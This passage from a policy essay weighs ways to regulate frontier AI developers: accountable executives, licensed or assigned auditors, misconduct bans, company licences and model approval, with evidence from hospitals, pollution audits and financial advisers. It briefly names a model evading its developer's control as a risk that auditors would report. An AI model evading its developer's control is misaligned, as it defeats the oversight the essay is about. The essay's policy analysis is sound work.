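The improvement came largely from appointing different people. In 2004, 99 per cent of the chief executives were doctors. The reform replaced many who had no management training, and raised the share with training by more than 35 percentage points. Hospitals whose new chief executives had studied management accounted for most of the gain, whether or not those executives were also doctors. Using a measure of each executive's ability, Muñoz and Otero estimate that better appointments alone would have reduced deaths by 5.5 per cent, about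 two-thirds of the whole effect. They warn that the training itself may not be the cause, because better managers may be more likely to study management.

Higher pay seems to have helped by attracting candidates rather than by making chief executives work harder. New chief executives earned about 25 per cent more than their predecessors. But performance did not improve in the few hospitals that reappointed the existing chief through the new process. It also did not improve after 2016, when the government raised pay only for chief executives who were doctors. The reform also included performance pay, but its targets were too badly designed to have much effect.

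So the study supports choosing executives carefully more than threatening them afterwards. The most promising part of the British banking rules may therefore be that the regulator approves executives before they are appointed. The study is also a reason not to reserve the top safety job at an AI company for licensed engineers, since Chile's old custom of appointing only doctors had kept out better managers.

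Two things limit the comparison. First, a similar study in Britain found little evidence that hospital chief executives affected performance, although hospitals there chose them without strict criteria. Second, a hospital's owners want fewer deaths, whereas a frontier developer's board might use a competitive process to find whoever can release models fastest. A regulator would therefore have to judge candidates on safety.

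No such rule is close to becoming law for American AI developers. In December the six companies in the White House's AI accord set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A board review could lead a company to name an executive, but the accord is voluntary.

### Outside auditors

Auditors can give regulators information that a company would rather keep private, and a company cannot dismiss them for an honest report as easily as it can dismiss an employee. They could check that dangerous tests are isolated, that agents' work is properly reviewed, and that the company follows its own safety policy. There are also far fewer auditors than engineers.

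Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline also reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the agreement is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the companies can choose a lenient auditor or ignore a critical one.

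Draft laws in Congress differ on whether auditors should need a licence. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, license audit organisations. Any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor and give it enough access to check whether the company followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The center could revoke an auditor's licence for a serious lack of independence or for using obsolete methods. The second ground sensibly addresses the problem of exams that go out of date, because auditors would have to keep up with the field to keep their licences.

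Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill with looser rules. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises it from Politico's account. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control, would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*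 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter more than whether the auditor has a licence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. But all the auditors already had official approval, so approval alone had not kept them honest.

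By that standard, both American drafts are flawed. Anthropic's rule on payment would not help much, because an evaluator whose fee is guaranteed this year still wants the contract next year. Obernolte's draft also leaves the developer to hire its auditor, though the threat of losing a licence would provide some discipline. It would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, whereas Sharma wants engineers to face malpractice suits. A regulator could assign auditors instead and charge the developers for them.

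The threat of revocation may also be weak while there are few qualified auditors. If the center had licensed only three and revoked one licence, the other two might not have enough staff to take over the work. Financial regulators have faced this problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen left four large accountancy firms to audit nearly all the biggest companies.

Requiring every individual auditor to complete long training would make the shortage worse and might not improve the audits. The economist John Barrios studied the extra year of education required of American accountants and found fewer candidates and no improvement in quality. Many states have since decided to accept more work experience instead. Britain is taking a gentler approach to people who check AI systems. In September 2025, its government proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills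 needed, possibly followed by professional certification or registration.

Audits must also be frequent, because models change quickly. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require an independent assessment of catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If a fault appeared at a random time, the next assessment would come two months later on average, compared with six months under yearly audits. Obernolte's draft could block such a law, because for three years it would override state rules aimed at AI model development.

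The same draft would allow the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for all its work, including licensing auditors. This is less than a third of the yearly cost of the middle version of a general licence. Developers would also have to pay for the audits and for staff time spent helping the auditors.

### Bans after misconduct

A government can let anyone enter an occupation but ban people who have behaved badly. British courts, for instance, can disqualify someone from running a company for up to 15 years, although nobody needs a licence to become a director. Such a ban keeps a licence's main threat without its entry requirements. In the refusal game, a ban would deter engineers as much as losing a licence would, if the authorities imposed it as often.

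Research on American financial advisers suggests that bans could be well targeted. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. They would therefore account for about 35 per cent of it. If firms replaced them all with people who offended as often as the other advisers, misconduct would fall by about 30 per cent. Exam marks are a much less precise guide, since most low-scoring British doctors never receive a sanction.

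Financial advisers need licences and their records are public, yet 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs after misconduct found another job in the industry within a year. Regulators had the information but often did not act on it. An authority that banned AI engineers would have to be more willing to act, and it would also need investigators and clear rules about what counts as misconduct.

Bans also come too late to prevent a first offence. This matters little for financial advisers, who can harm one customer after another, because a ban still protects later customers. But a single mistake with a frontier model could be catastrophic. Many harmful decisions at AI companies also break no law, so they would not lead to a ban.

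*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a current American proposal by Sanders and Casar, would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who try to violate or get round its prohibitions, and a "corporate death penalty" on companies. Their summary of the bill does not mention barring anyone from working in AI. Prison is a stronger deterrent than a ban, but prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult when responsibility is spread across a large team. A ban with a lower standard of proof would be easier to use against a manager who had repeatedly ignored failed safety tests. Such a ban should cover executives as well as engineers.

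### Company licences and model approval

A company licence would cover executives, engineers and AI agents at once. A developer can replace an engineer who refuses to sign, but it would have to leave the country to find a more willing regulator.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a company licence with model approval. It would first pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it publicly (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,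 Sanders*, 2026). Reviewing plans before development could catch dangers that arise during internal use, which approval at release would miss.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies support it. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes a milder rule, under which a developer could not deploy an advanced system until the developer had met the requirements of a federal evaluation programme, including handing over information on request. Federal review is voluntary for now. An order of June 2026 lets security agencies examine some models early if developers agree, but gives them no power to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier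 Models* (2026) reports.

A regulator would know no more than the engineers about how to prove that a model is safe, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company would have to satisfy the department before releasing a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the bill would keep it off the market, while Anthropic's draft would allow its release. Hashim argues that Anthropic's version might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

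Rules for companies can also have serious drawbacks. Requiring approval delays useful models as well as dangerous ones, and a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a licence from a company whose products millions of people use. Fines are easier to impose but affect companies unequally. Obernolte's draft allows fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That would be 73 per cent of revenue for a company just above his $500 million threshold, but a small expense for the largest developers.

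### The measures and the causes of harm

An accountable executive, independent auditors and the threat of a ban would provide most of what a general licence offers: a personal duty, a check on the work and a punishment for ignoring danger. A short compulsory course could provide the training. Only the entry exam would be missing, and raising entry standards had little measurable benefit among teachers and accountants. The fifth premise therefore looks weak, as long as the narrower measures are compulsory and enforced. The table compares the narrower measures with a general licence on the five causes of harm at frontier developers.

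| Measure | People ignore known good practice | Nobody knows how to prevent the harm | Unsafe schedule or early release | AI agents do the work badly | Outsiders misuse the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certificate | Somewhat | No | No | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Accountable executive | Yes | Only by stopping the work | Yes, if regulators enforce the duty | Yes, by paying for proper review | Somewhat |
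| Independent auditors | Yes, with full access | They may find the danger but cannot remove it | Only if someone must act on their report | Somewhat, by checking samples | Somewhat |
| Bans on individuals | Mostly after a first offence | No | Yes, if executives are covered and a rule was broken | Only through the people in charge | No |
| Company licence | Yes | Only by stopping the work | Yes | Yes, by setting limits on unreviewed work | Somewhat |
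| Model approval | Somewhat | Only by refusing approval | Yes for public release, but not for internal use | Somewhat, if tests find the faults | Yes, by restricting who gets access |
| General licence for engineers | Yes | Only by stopping the work | Only if engineers can really refuse | Somewhat | Somewhat |
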